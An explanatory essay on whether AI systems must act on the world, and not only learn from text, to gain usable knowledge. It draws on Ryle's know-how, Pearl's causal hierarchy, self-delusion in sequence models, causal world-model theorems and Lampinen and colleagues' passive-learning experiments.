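# Learning by acting and learning from text: what interaction and feedback add

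## The claim and the four things it can mean

A language model gets most of its knowledge by predicting text that people have written. Some researchers in AI, neuroscience and philosophy think knowledge of the world becomes usable only when a system can act on the world and see what its actions do. Others point out that models trained on text already make plans, write working programs and operate software tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares AI agents with brains, sets out both positions and leaves the question open. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, 2024) takes a strong form of the first position. It argues that living things constantly test their models of the world by intervening in it, and that "passive" generative AI lacks this grounding, which the article considers essential to genuine understanding.

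Part of the disagreement comes from the wording, because "a system needs to act" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others. Telling them apart requires some terminology.

### Learning from text

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, they take a huge body of existing text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token did come next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that this token would have had a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers

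L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of the text. The x's are fixed before training starts. Suppose the model puts 90% on "salt" and the author wrote "sugar". The parameters shift a little, but the text carries on from "sugar", exactly as it would have if the model had been right. No prediction changes the text that comes next. Pretraining is therefore passive learning: learning from data that the learner had no part in producing or choosing.

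"Passive" describes only the learner here, since the people who wrote the text often learned by acting. Cookery writers, for example, had many failed attempts before they wrote their recipes. A model trained on text reads about many such experiments without running any of them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* makes the general point that human records concentrate solutions and corrections that an agent would need a lot of exploration to rediscover.

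### Acting, feedback and reward

In active learning, the learner's own choices or actions determine what data it gets. (Machine-learning textbooks often use the term more narrowly, for a learner that picks which examples a person should label.) Reinforcement learning is the best-known way of learning from one's own actions. It needs a policy, which is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has seen so far, and a reward, which is a number that scores how things went. The system observes its situation, the policy picks an action, the world changes, and a new observation arrives, sometimes with a reward. A training algorithm then updates the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, and the loop starts again. The quantity to raise is

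J(θ) = E[Σₜ rₜ], averaged over the runs that policy π_θ produces

where rₜ is the reward at step t. In the pretraining formula, θ affects only the predictions. Here it also affects which data exist at all: a policy that never tries lemon juice collects no data about lemon juice. Whatever the system observes as a result of its own action is feedback, with or without a score. A curdled sauce is feedback even if nobody gives it a mark.

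Acting in this sense does not require a body. An actuator is any channel through which a system's output changes something outside it, such as a motor, a ranked list shown to users, or an order sent to a stock exchange. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied to the roboticist Rodney Brooks that software environments let researchers study agents in a real setting at low cost, without first solving the mechanics of perception and movement. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) described a "softbot" with file transfer, remote login and e-mail as its effectors and internet search facilities as its sensors. Agents built on language models have much the same design. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt listing the available tools, the model writes an action, and the program executes it and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats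 until a stopping condition is met.

A system can have such a loop without learning through it. A thermostat, an example from the essay *Feedback is central to agency*, reads the temperature, switches the heater on when the room is too cold, and reads again. It responds to the consequences of its own behaviour, but its rule never changes. A language model with frozen parameters and access to a command line is somewhere in between, since earlier results stay in its prompt and can influence what it does next. Whether a system acted during training, while its parameters were still changing, is therefore a separate question from whether it can act when it is used.

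Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) built on this difference in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether an agent could learn how to experiment from a textbook of past experiments and then carry out new ones successfully. They found that it could, provided it can intervene at test time. This result is evidence against the need to act during training, but not against the need to act during use.

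The difference also affects how much we can conclude from today's models. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of a language model's learning took place in passive pretraining. By 2026, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* described developers increasingly training agents by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use. Such an agent's skill with tools is weak evidence about what text alone can teach, unless we know what training followed pretraining.

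### Four readings, and one sauce

Suppose a woman has read every cookery book in a large library but has never cooked. She wants to make hollandaise, a sauce of egg yolks and butter that curdles if it gets too hot.

**Reading 1: some knowledge cannot be acquired without acting.** No book in the library mentions that the left-hand ring on the cook's stove runs hot. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's "octopus" argument, that the form of language does not by itself convey what it refers to, fits this reading. So does part of David Silver and Richard Sutton's call for an "era of experience", since no human record contains what humans have yet to discover. But the cook may well have read that she can compare two rings by timing how long the same pan of water takes to boil on each. In that case she lacks only the fact, which one trial at the stove supplies. This reading could easily be true of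 particular facts without being true of the methods for finding them.

**Reading 2: the knowledge can be acquired, but it is too inaccurate to act on.** She knows that hollandaise curdles when it overheats, but she thinks she has two minutes when she has forty seconds. This kind of error would never show up in conversation. It also compounds as she cooks, because each wrong step leaves the pan in a state that the books describe less well. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that models trained on passive records have the same weakness: they can discuss a course of action fluently while having poorly grounded estimates of whether it is feasible and how to recover if it fails. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which covers systems' internal means of predicting what will happen next, allows that text prediction may yield implicit knowledge of the world. It adds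 that training on records of interaction can further improve predictions of what actions cause. This is fairly weak support for the reading, because predictions that can be improved may already have been good enough, and the records could in principle come from somebody else's interactions. The accuracy needed also depends on the dish, since soup tolerates larger errors than hollandaise.

**Reading 3: the system has accurate knowledge but does not use it when acting.** The cook knows that slowly whisking in a fresh yolk will usually rescue a curdled sauce, but when hers curdles, she panics and pours it down the sink. She doesn't need to learn a new fact, though practice might help her remember this one when she needs it. With language models, the cause may just be the prompt. Small changes to the prompt format or the tool descriptions can change what a model does on the same task, so a model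 can look less capable than it is. In that case, rewriting the prompt may fix the problem without further training.

**Reading 4: all of it can be learned passively, but less efficiently.** A cook with enough books, including minute-by-minute accounts of failed sauces, would eventually learn what practice teaches, but a weekend at the stove would get her there sooner. Gwern Branwen's essay on tool and agent AIs argues partly along these lines, because an agent can seek out the data it most needs. This is the most modest of the four readings, and text could also turn out to be the more efficient teacher, because books record failures that readers then don't have to repeat. This matters more when failures are expensive, as with crashed lorries, than when they only waste eggs.

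| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cannot be acquired without acting | Two situations that look the same in every available record but call for different actions | A learner that never acted in training, and cannot experiment during use, still succeeds where its records seemed to leave the answer open |
| 2. Acquired, but too inaccurate | Predictions miss by more than the task tolerates, and the learner's own trials shrink the error | Further trials leave the success rate where it was |
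| 3. Accurate, but unused | Correct answers to questions alongside wrong actions in the same situation, and a bare reminder repairs the action | Failures in action match wrong answers to questions |
| 4. Available passively at a higher cost | Both routes reach the same level, the passive one with more data, time or money | The passive learner levels off lower however much data it gets, or gets there more cheaply |

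We cannot tell which problem the cook has from a curdled sauce alone, but questioning her afterwards helps a good deal. If she names the remedy straight away, more reading would not have saved the sauce. If she is sure she had another minute, she misjudged how much time she had.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers had a version of this argument long before language models. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) drew the standard distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He argued that knowing facts, however many, is not enough to know how to do something. A clever chess player could teach a stupid one every rule and maxim, and the pupil could recite them all and still play badly. Likewise, someone might accept any number of general truths about which actions lead to which results and still not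 know how to cook.

Ryle's main argument is a regress. If applying a rule intelligently required knowing a further truth about how to apply it, then applying that truth would require knowing another, and nobody could ever begin. Hornsby (2011), in *Ryle's Knowing how and knowing how to act*, takes the central point to be that putting propositional knowledge into practice requires knowledge that is not propositional. Ryle also contrasted "museum-possession" of knowledge with "workshop-possession", which is close to the difference between the cook at dinner and the cook at the stove.

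Intellectualists, who think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, reject this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, one of their replies to the regress is that people often use what they know automatically, as when someone leaves a room by turning the doorknob without considering any proposition about doorknobs. A harder case for them is a person who watches a swimmer and learns truly that "that is a way in which you could swim too", but still can't swim. Many intellectualists answer that this person knows the fact but lacks a "practical" way of representing it. Critics find the idea of a practical representation obscure or even circular. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tries to make it precise by comparing practical representations to computer programs, which break a task into steps that the system can already execute.

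Pavese's comparison is useful even for someone who sides with Ryle. How much skill a text can convey depends on what its reader can already do. For example, a person can use the instruction "Whisk over a low heat until thick" if they can whisk and can recognise when the mixture is thick.

Ryle gives the most direct support to Reading 3. He also held that people can be told truths but learn methods only through exercises that someone corrects. It is less clear what follows for language models, because pretraining looks rather like a corrected exercise. The model predicts each next token of a text, and the actual token corrects the prediction. The result is arguably know-how. It may cover much of what it takes to produce a proof or a program, but it covers much less of what it takes to make hollandaise.

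### Could action define knowledge?

If knowledge were simply whatever makes effective action possible, the claim would be nearly true by definition. Flint (2021) tried out such a definition in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. Flint wanted a physical test of whether an object contains knowledge. Measuring the amount of information had failed as a test, because raw sensor recordings can contain more information about a place than a useful model of it does.

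Flint describes a person who grows up in a community that bans all technology, moves to the modern world, and struggles to find food, housing and health care until a stranger explains how to use a search engine. The newcomer's prospects are now better across a wide range of possible worlds, but worse in those where search engines exist and give false answers, because false answers could not have harmed someone who didn't use search engines. Flint proposes that acquiring knowledge means committing oneself to the world being a certain way, so one could measure knowledge by how strongly an agent's expected performance depends on what its environment is like.

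The test that goes with the proposal is to move the agent suddenly into a different environment, compare its performance with what it would have achieved there from the start, and repeat this for many similar environments. The more the move systematically lowers its performance, the more the agent had learned about the environment it left. A go-kart that has detected a right-hand bend and planned for it will do badly if the bend suddenly turns left. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, and then corrects, does equally well either way. Adding a data recorder to this second kart doesn't change how it drives, so its recordings don't count as knowledge under the test, which is the result Flint wanted. The cook does have knowledge by this test, because once she has learned to keep the left-hand ring low, her first sauce on a friend's normal stove will thicken very slowly.

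Flint then gives an objection that defeats the definition. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this definition it contained no knowledge, yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map. Charlie Steiner replied that we call the map knowledge because we expect that somebody could read it. Another commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* pointed out that the objection also applies to the data recorder, since somebody could retrieve that too, and suggested distinguishing what an object contains from how easily a given agent can extract it. The map and the recorder would then differ mainly in how much computation a driver or helmsman needs before steering by them. A further comment made the definition relative to an agent, so that a parchment holds knowledge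 of the coast for a navigator to the extent that the navigator can adapt to the coast by looking at the parchment alone.

The agent-relative version seems the most promising for language models because it makes access a matter of degree. A fact that researchers can extract from a model's parameters, but that never influences the commands the model issues, is like the sunken map. A fact that another model could reach only after a long calculation is more like the recordings on the go-kart. If we defined knowledge by the actions it produces, we would have to call both models ignorant, and would probably look for more training data even though the first model needs something else.

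## Why watching does not settle what an action would cause

Two situations can look the same in every available record and still call for different actions, so a passive learner can't learn some things from those records. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what, can construct exact examples of such pairs. They can use the same mathematics to work out what would tell the two situations apart, and an experiment is only one option.

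### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is association, which covers what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, a shop can learn from its sales data that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred.

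The next level is intervention. Suppose the shop wants to know what would happen if it doubled its prices. Its sales data can mislead it, because whatever caused earlier price rises, such as a shortage, may also have affected what customers bought. The notation P(y | do(x)) stands for the probability of y if someone sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines X.

Counterfactuals are at the top. They are questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, Joe spent two years at college and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? Nobody can test this directly by experiment, because Joe cannot go through the same years twice.

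*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented drug that looks very different at each of the three levels. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% develop high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes it survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients survive, as do 30% of the others.

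| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, how many would it have saved? | About 2% |

The drug looks excellent in the records because resistance influences both who gets it (through blood pressure) and who survives. A hidden cause that affects both an action and its outcome is called a confounder. A system that learned to predict survival from these records would correctly give a patient whose doctor had prescribed the drug a high chance of surviving. But if a hospital prescribed the drug to everyone because of this prediction, people would die as a result.

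### What the records leave open

The hospital may not need an experiment to find this out. Suppose it also records blood pressure, Z, and knows that nothing else links the decision to prescribe with the patient's chances. Then it can use the adjustment formula that Pearl gives for this case:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The calculation compares patients who have the same blood pressure, then averages the results over the blood pressures in the whole population. Among patients with high blood pressure, who make up 23.75% of the total, everyone who took the drug survived. Among the rest, 1.6% of those who took it survived. The weighted average is 25%, the correct survival rate with the drug, and computing it didn't require changing anyone's prescription. The same calculation for going without the drug gives the correct 40%.

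The weak point is the assumption that nothing else links the doctor's decision to the patient's survival. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a second set of mechanisms that would generate exactly the same records, but in which the drug has no effect. In this version, whatever sways a doctor's decision also helps to determine whether the patient survives. About 44% of patients would survive whether everyone took the drug or nobody did, yet the adjustment formula would still return 25% and 40%. Because the records are identical, no analysis of them can show the hospital which set of mechanisms produced them.

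The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, generalises this. For almost any system of causes, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered, unless one adds assumptions. Here "almost any" means that if we drew the causal mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. The exceptions occur only in the step from intervention to counterfactuals. There are none in the step from association to intervention, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the exact probabilities. More computing power doesn't help either.

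Observation can leave out much of what we need to predict the effects of actions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but answering every interventional question takes a number of bits that grows with n². These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how large the gap is in ordinary problems.

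The theorem applies only to a learner that makes no assumptions, and it doesn't imply that every causal question is unanswerable from observation. In practice, researchers nearly always make some assumptions, often based on expert knowledge of the subject. Bareinboim and colleagues note that even fairly mild assumptions, roughly that the causal diagram is no more complicated than the data require, often let researchers recover parts of the diagram from observation alone.

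Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that a machine learning system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, is "back to level-1 of the hierarchy", however sophisticated the objective. This follows for a learner that receives only passive measurements and has no helpful assumptions. Language models fit that description less well, because much text reports what happened when somebody intervened. Pearl's remedy was to give machines causal models, not to make them act. He says the effect of an intervention can be estimated by running a randomised trial or by calculating it from a causal model. So his argument counts against learning without a causal model, and only indirectly against learning without acting.

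### The prize and the frog

A model can also predict the records perfectly and still be wrong about its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. An onlooker records which box the expert opens, a, and what comes out of it, but never learns θ. Suppose a model trains on a record long enough to make all its probabilities exactly right.

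Before the expert moves, the model cannot tell which box it will be:

P(a = 1) = P(a = 2) = 1/2

If the expert opens box 1, the choice gives away where the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

The model can then predict the outcome with certainty:

P(prize | a = 1) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) × 1 + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) × 0 = 1

All of this is correct, as the expert never finds a frog.

Now the model takes the expert's place without being given θ. The obvious way to imitate the expert is to sample an action from the model's own predictions, which give each box probability 1/2. Suppose this picks box 1. If the surrounding program adds "a = 1" to the history and has the model predict what comes next, the same formulas apply, and the model predicts a prize with probability 1. It would do the same for box 2, but the true probability is 1/2 in either case. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion,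 in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The expert's choice was evidence about θ because θ caused it. A coin toss caused the model's choice, so that choice carries no information about where the prize is. To treat it as an intervention is to cut the link from θ to a, which leaves the probabilities for θ where they were:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

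The interventional calculation removes the delusion and also lets the model learn from finding a frog. If box 1 contains a frog, the prize is in box 2 with probability 1. The deluded calculation gave a frog probability zero, so there is no well-defined way to update on finding one.

This correction depends on knowing or assuming that the prize was in place before anyone chose a box, which the records don't show. As Ortega and colleagues point out, if opening a box came first and caused the prize to be in it, the onlooker would have written down exactly the same record, but the right value of P(prize | do(a)) would be 1. This is nearly the simplest version of the hospital's problem.

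### How a delusion survives bad results

A few bad outcomes may not correct the model. *Shaking the foundations* illustrates why with its second game, which has five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator isn't told which arm is best.

Suppose arm 1 is best, but the imitator happens to pull arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as though the expert had made it, the pull multiplies the odds of "arm 3 is best" over "arm 1 is best" by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double despite the loss, which makes the imitator more likely to pull arm 3 again. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the failure changes the odds, and they fall to a third of what they were.

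Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The imitator that conditioned on its own pulls settled on the best arm in one run and stuck mostly to a wrong arm in the other two. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions ended up favouring the best arm in all three. Three runs are very few, but the difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

The paper also describes how to train a model to avoid the problem. The model takes its own actions, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done. The training loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's choice. The model's own action stays in its history but is never used as the correct answer, so the model learns not to treat that action as a clue to the hidden facts.

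This method needs an expert available during training. With only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, training cannot continue once the learner's choice differs from the recorded one, because nobody knows what would have happened next. Switching to another demonstration that begins with the learner's choice doesn't work either, since the prize may have been in a different place that time. Adding more demonstrations would not fix this. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem, and thought that solving it would require assumptions about the hidden cause. This is the closest their argument comes to showing that a learner has to act during training, though the right assumptions might make acting unnecessary.

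### When the action is a sentence

Language models are exposed to this problem because each token they produce becomes part of the text from which they predict the next one. If a person writes that a café serves cheeseburgers, this is some evidence that she has seen the menu, but the same sentence sampled from a model is no evidence of what the café serves. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the result with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and then answers "cheeseburgers" when asked again.

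In symbols, let θ now stand for whatever the writer of a text knows and the model doesn't. A user writes the words x₁ and x₃, and the model writes x₂ in between. The model should then weigh the possible values of θ by

P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

If a person had written x₂ as well, there would be another factor, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), which is the probability that someone with that knowledge would write x₂ after x₁. A model that only predicts the next token of human text includes this factor no matter who wrote x₂.

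If no hidden cause affects both actions and outcomes, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, so there is no self-delusion. The difference also shrinks when the context reveals the task. An imitator that can see which box holds the prize doesn't need to infer its location from its own actions, and a chatbot with the menu in its prompt doesn't need to infer what is on the menu from its own answers. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to make little difference in many practical domains.

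Their chatbot conversation is invented, so it isn't evidence of how strong the effect is in real models. A direct test would run the same conversation in two versions, with an unsupported claim attributed to the user in one and to the model in the other, and measure how far each version shifts the later answers. Chat formats mark who wrote what, so a chat model has the information it needs to treat the two differently, but whether it does depends on how it learned to use those marks in training.

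*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure, "predictor-policy incoherence", which can arise when the training data contain a few excellent players and many bad ones. In chess, a queen sacrifice may win if a master plays the rest of the game. But most people who give up their queen have blundered and go on to lose, so a model of ordinary games correctly associates the move with losing. If developers then use the model to choose moves, it will avoid the sacrifice even where the best policy would make it. This can happen even if the model has full information about the position, because the error is in the assumption about who will play the following moves.

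Imitation learning has a better-known problem that looks similar. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of human drivers, braking tends to continue in the moments after the light comes on, so an imitator may learn to brake because the light is on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats this and self-delusion as cases of one problem, with the hazard on the road as the confounder, but Ortega and colleagues consider self-delusion unrelated to confounding in the observations. The distinction seems worth keeping because the remedies differ. If the camera shows the road, enough varied data could teach the imitator to brake for the hazard and ignore the light, whereas no amount of the same kind of data would help the imitator in the two-box example.

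### What a capable agent must have learned

The argument so far has been about what a learner can get from data. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also argued from an agent's success back to what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Something then changes one or more of the environment's variables, for example by fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't try random decisions to see how these patients respond. To keep deciding well, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases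 produce symptoms.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, then its decisions alone determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that influences the payoff. Their method is to find the mixtures at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose one change makes option A better and another makes option B better. If we apply the first with probability p and the second otherwise, the agent will switch from B to A at some value of p. From that value we can calculate how large A's advantage under the first change is relative to B's advantage under the second. With enough of these switching points, we can reconstruct the whole model.

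Real agents make mistakes, so the paper also allows for some regret, the amount by which the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The causal model that one can recover is then approximate and may omit weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. The paper also proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

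The theorem's assumptions are fairly demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to all the variables in its environment, and one that copes with fewer may have learned only part of the causal model. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem leaves out a negligible set of finely tuned cases. The decision also must not affect the payoff by changing the environment. A diagnosis meets this condition, but a cook's whisking doesn't, because it changes the sauce. Richens and Everitt say this last condition mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect they could drop it.

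Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents whose actions change the world. Their environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other, and at least two actions. The chance that action a leads from state s to state s′ is a fixed number P. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps ("first reach this state, then that one") or a choice between several such sequences. Whatever the goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. One can then extract from its behaviour an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

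|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if a transition happens half the time (P = 1/2) and an agent succeeds half as often as it could (δ = 1/2) on goals of up to 11 steps, the error is at most 0.32. For goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs an accurate model to achieve this success rate on long goals. But for rare transitions the error can be large compared with P itself, so an imperfect agent may know little about rare events.

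The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We let the agent choose between having the door open at most k times in n presses and having it open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. As we raise k, its choice switches near the typical number of openings, so dividing the value of k at the switch by n gives an estimate of the probability that a press opens the door.

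The bound is useless when n = 1, and a better proof would not fix this. Richens and colleagues show that a myopic agent, which only pursues goals it must reach with its next action, can behave optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent tested failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The theorem has limits that matter for language models. It doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. It proves that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The transition probabilities also generally don't determine which of two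 variables that change together causes the other, so an agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals in one environment than to cope with changes to that environment.

Both theorems concern what an agent must have learned, and neither implies that it had to learn this by acting. The proofs start from a finished policy and hold however the agent was trained. In the 2025 experiment, the agents learned from recordings of random actions they had not chosen. Because the actions were random, no hidden cause could affect both an action and its outcome, so the recordings showed what each action does.

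The training data still have to determine the causal model. Otherwise, Richens and Everitt point out, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot be robust, whatever reward it trains on. Richens and colleagues do see a practical need for learning on the job, because some environments are too complex or unpredictable to model well enough beforehand. In those environments an agent will have to do some of its learning as it acts, and that learning can go only as fast as the environment responds.

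## Learning to act from records of what others tried

Suppose the hospital with the misleading drug records runs a trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. About 25% of the treated patients survive, compared with 40% of the rest. A doctor in another country who reads these figures in a journal is learning passively, but she can still tell from them what the drug does, because the coin toss kept patients' resistance from influencing who was treated.

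In reply to arguments like Pearl's, Lampinen and colleagues write that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Their examples from the text that language models train on include scientific articles and accounts of somebody debugging a program. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which uses a language model to choose experiments, makes the related argument that a model learns how scientists word causal claims, and that this wording reflects real causes because the scientists understood them.

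Not every report of an action describes an intervention in Pearl's sense. A doctor might write that she gave the drug to a hundred patients and 74 survived. If she mostly picked patients with high blood pressure, her report is no more useful to a reader than the hospital's original records. A sentence explaining how she picked them would help the reader more than results from another thousand patients.

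*Language and Experience* (2025) offers a way to combine other people's reports with one's own trials. Its agent learns the rules of simple games and weighs each theory T of the rules by

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

where E is the agent's own experience and L is advice from others. Suppose our cook thinks there is a 10% chance that her left-hand ring runs hot. The previous tenant would mention it with probability 0.8 if it did, and with probability 0.02 if it didn't. If he mentions it, the odds go from 1:9 to 40:9, or about 82%, before she has switched the stove on. The calculation assumes that the tenant knows what he is talking about. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) attaches a similar condition to its claim that a description can be just as useful as a demonstration or direct experience: the teacher must be one the learner trusts.

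### Learning how to experiment

Reports of experiments can teach a reader about systems that somebody has already tested. For a system nobody has tested, the reader needs a method, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that passive learning can supply that too. Imagine recordings of an expert who deals with many systems, each made of n variables with unknown causal links. In every recording, the expert begins by setting each variable in turn and noting what else changes:

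do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ)

The expert then receives a goal, such as making X₃ as large as possible, and uses the results of its experiments to choose an action. The experiments follow the same routine every time, so an imitator can learn the routine by rote and carry it out on a new system as easily as on an old one. The results then contain the information that identifies the links. If variables have effects only in combination, the routine must also test combinations. The imitator still has to learn how to choose a good action from the results, but it can in principle do so because the recordings show both the results and the expert's actions.

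This also explains why the imitator avoids the error in the example of the prize and the frog, where the expert knew something that the record left out. Here the expert starts out ignorant and plans from experiments whose results are all in the record, so its choices depend on little that the imitator can't see.

To test whether neural networks learn this way, Lampinen and colleagues began with systems of five variables, A to E. Every episode had a new causal graph, with new link strengths and noise levels. The agent experimented for five steps, setting one variable to 4 or −4 at each step. It was then cued to make a particular variable as large as possible. It trained by behavioural cloning on the expert's recordings, so its own actions never affected its training data. The recordings covered 1,277 graph structures. D did not influence E in any of them, even indirectly, although a common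 cause could make the two correlated.

The test used graphs in which the strongest influence on E came through D. In the harder version, setting D was the best way to raise E, which had never been true in training. The agent had to discover the link through its own experiments and then use it, and it earned close to the maximum reward. This is impressive because each variable had its own place in the network's inputs and outputs, and nothing in the design indicated that a lesson about A would also apply to D.

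An agent could also earn some reward with a shortcut, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with two such rules and two others based on correlations. The choices matched the optimal strategy clearly more often than they matched any of the four rules.

The agent did much worse when it could only watch the variables fluctuate on their own at test time instead of intervening, though watching was better than nothing. Variety in the recordings mattered too. With 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, the agent coped less well with new graphs, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit.

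Testing every variable soon becomes impractical, so another experiment used ten variables of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert tested only them. When the agent met a set of five that had never come up during training, it learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone.

### The magic wand and the value of explanations

The next experiments replaced lists of numbers with images. An agent sees objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these dimensions is secretly "correct", and the agent earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in that dimension. In three practice trials, it has a magic wand that changes a feature of an object. For example, it can turn one object into the only square, pick it up, and see whether it earns a reward. In the final trial, it has no wand, and each object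 is unique in a different dimension.

Agents trained by imitation handled new combinations of features about as well as familiar ones. Their training also included a harder arrangement, in which changing one object makes a *different* object unique. In training, this arrangement applied to at most two dimensions at once, but the agents also coped when it applied to all three.

The agents learned far more when, during training, they also had to predict a sentence explaining what had just happened, for example that the hidden feature was shape and this object was the only square one. In a separate experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture together, so the rewards couldn't reveal which dimension mattered, however much data the agents had. Once no single object was unique in all three, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape,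 and agents trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations may be the "reference to the world outside the data" that Pearl found missing from machine learning.

Their last experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They described the wand game in words and put four complete example games in the prompt. In these games the correct dimension was always one of the same two, say colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third dimension was correct. At each choice, the program took the option the model gave the highest probability.

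Chinchilla generally succeeded when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success in new games that depended on the two familiar dimensions, but it didn't extend the method to the third.

The set-up helped the model considerably. Lampinen and colleagues wrote ten candidate prompts for each condition and kept the one that scored best on games with the two familiar dimensions. The expert in the examples also tested all three dimensions in a fixed order, so the examples given to Chinchilla included tests of texture, though never successful ones. When the expert stopped testing as soon as it had found the answer, examples about colour and shape contained no test of texture, and performance on texture fell drastically. The result therefore shows that a text-trained model can extend an experimental routine from a few worked examples, but it is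 weaker evidence that such a model would devise the routine unprompted.

### Conditions and later tests

The argument requires data that contain somebody's interventions, as well as a chance to intervene at test time. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that their causal graphs were small and contained no loops, the agents had few possible actions, and each network had exactly the inputs and outputs its task required. They explicitly don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. They cite evidence that people, animals and reinforcement learners can all learn more effectively or efficiently by acting, and they expect models with some interactive training to develop more robust strategies.

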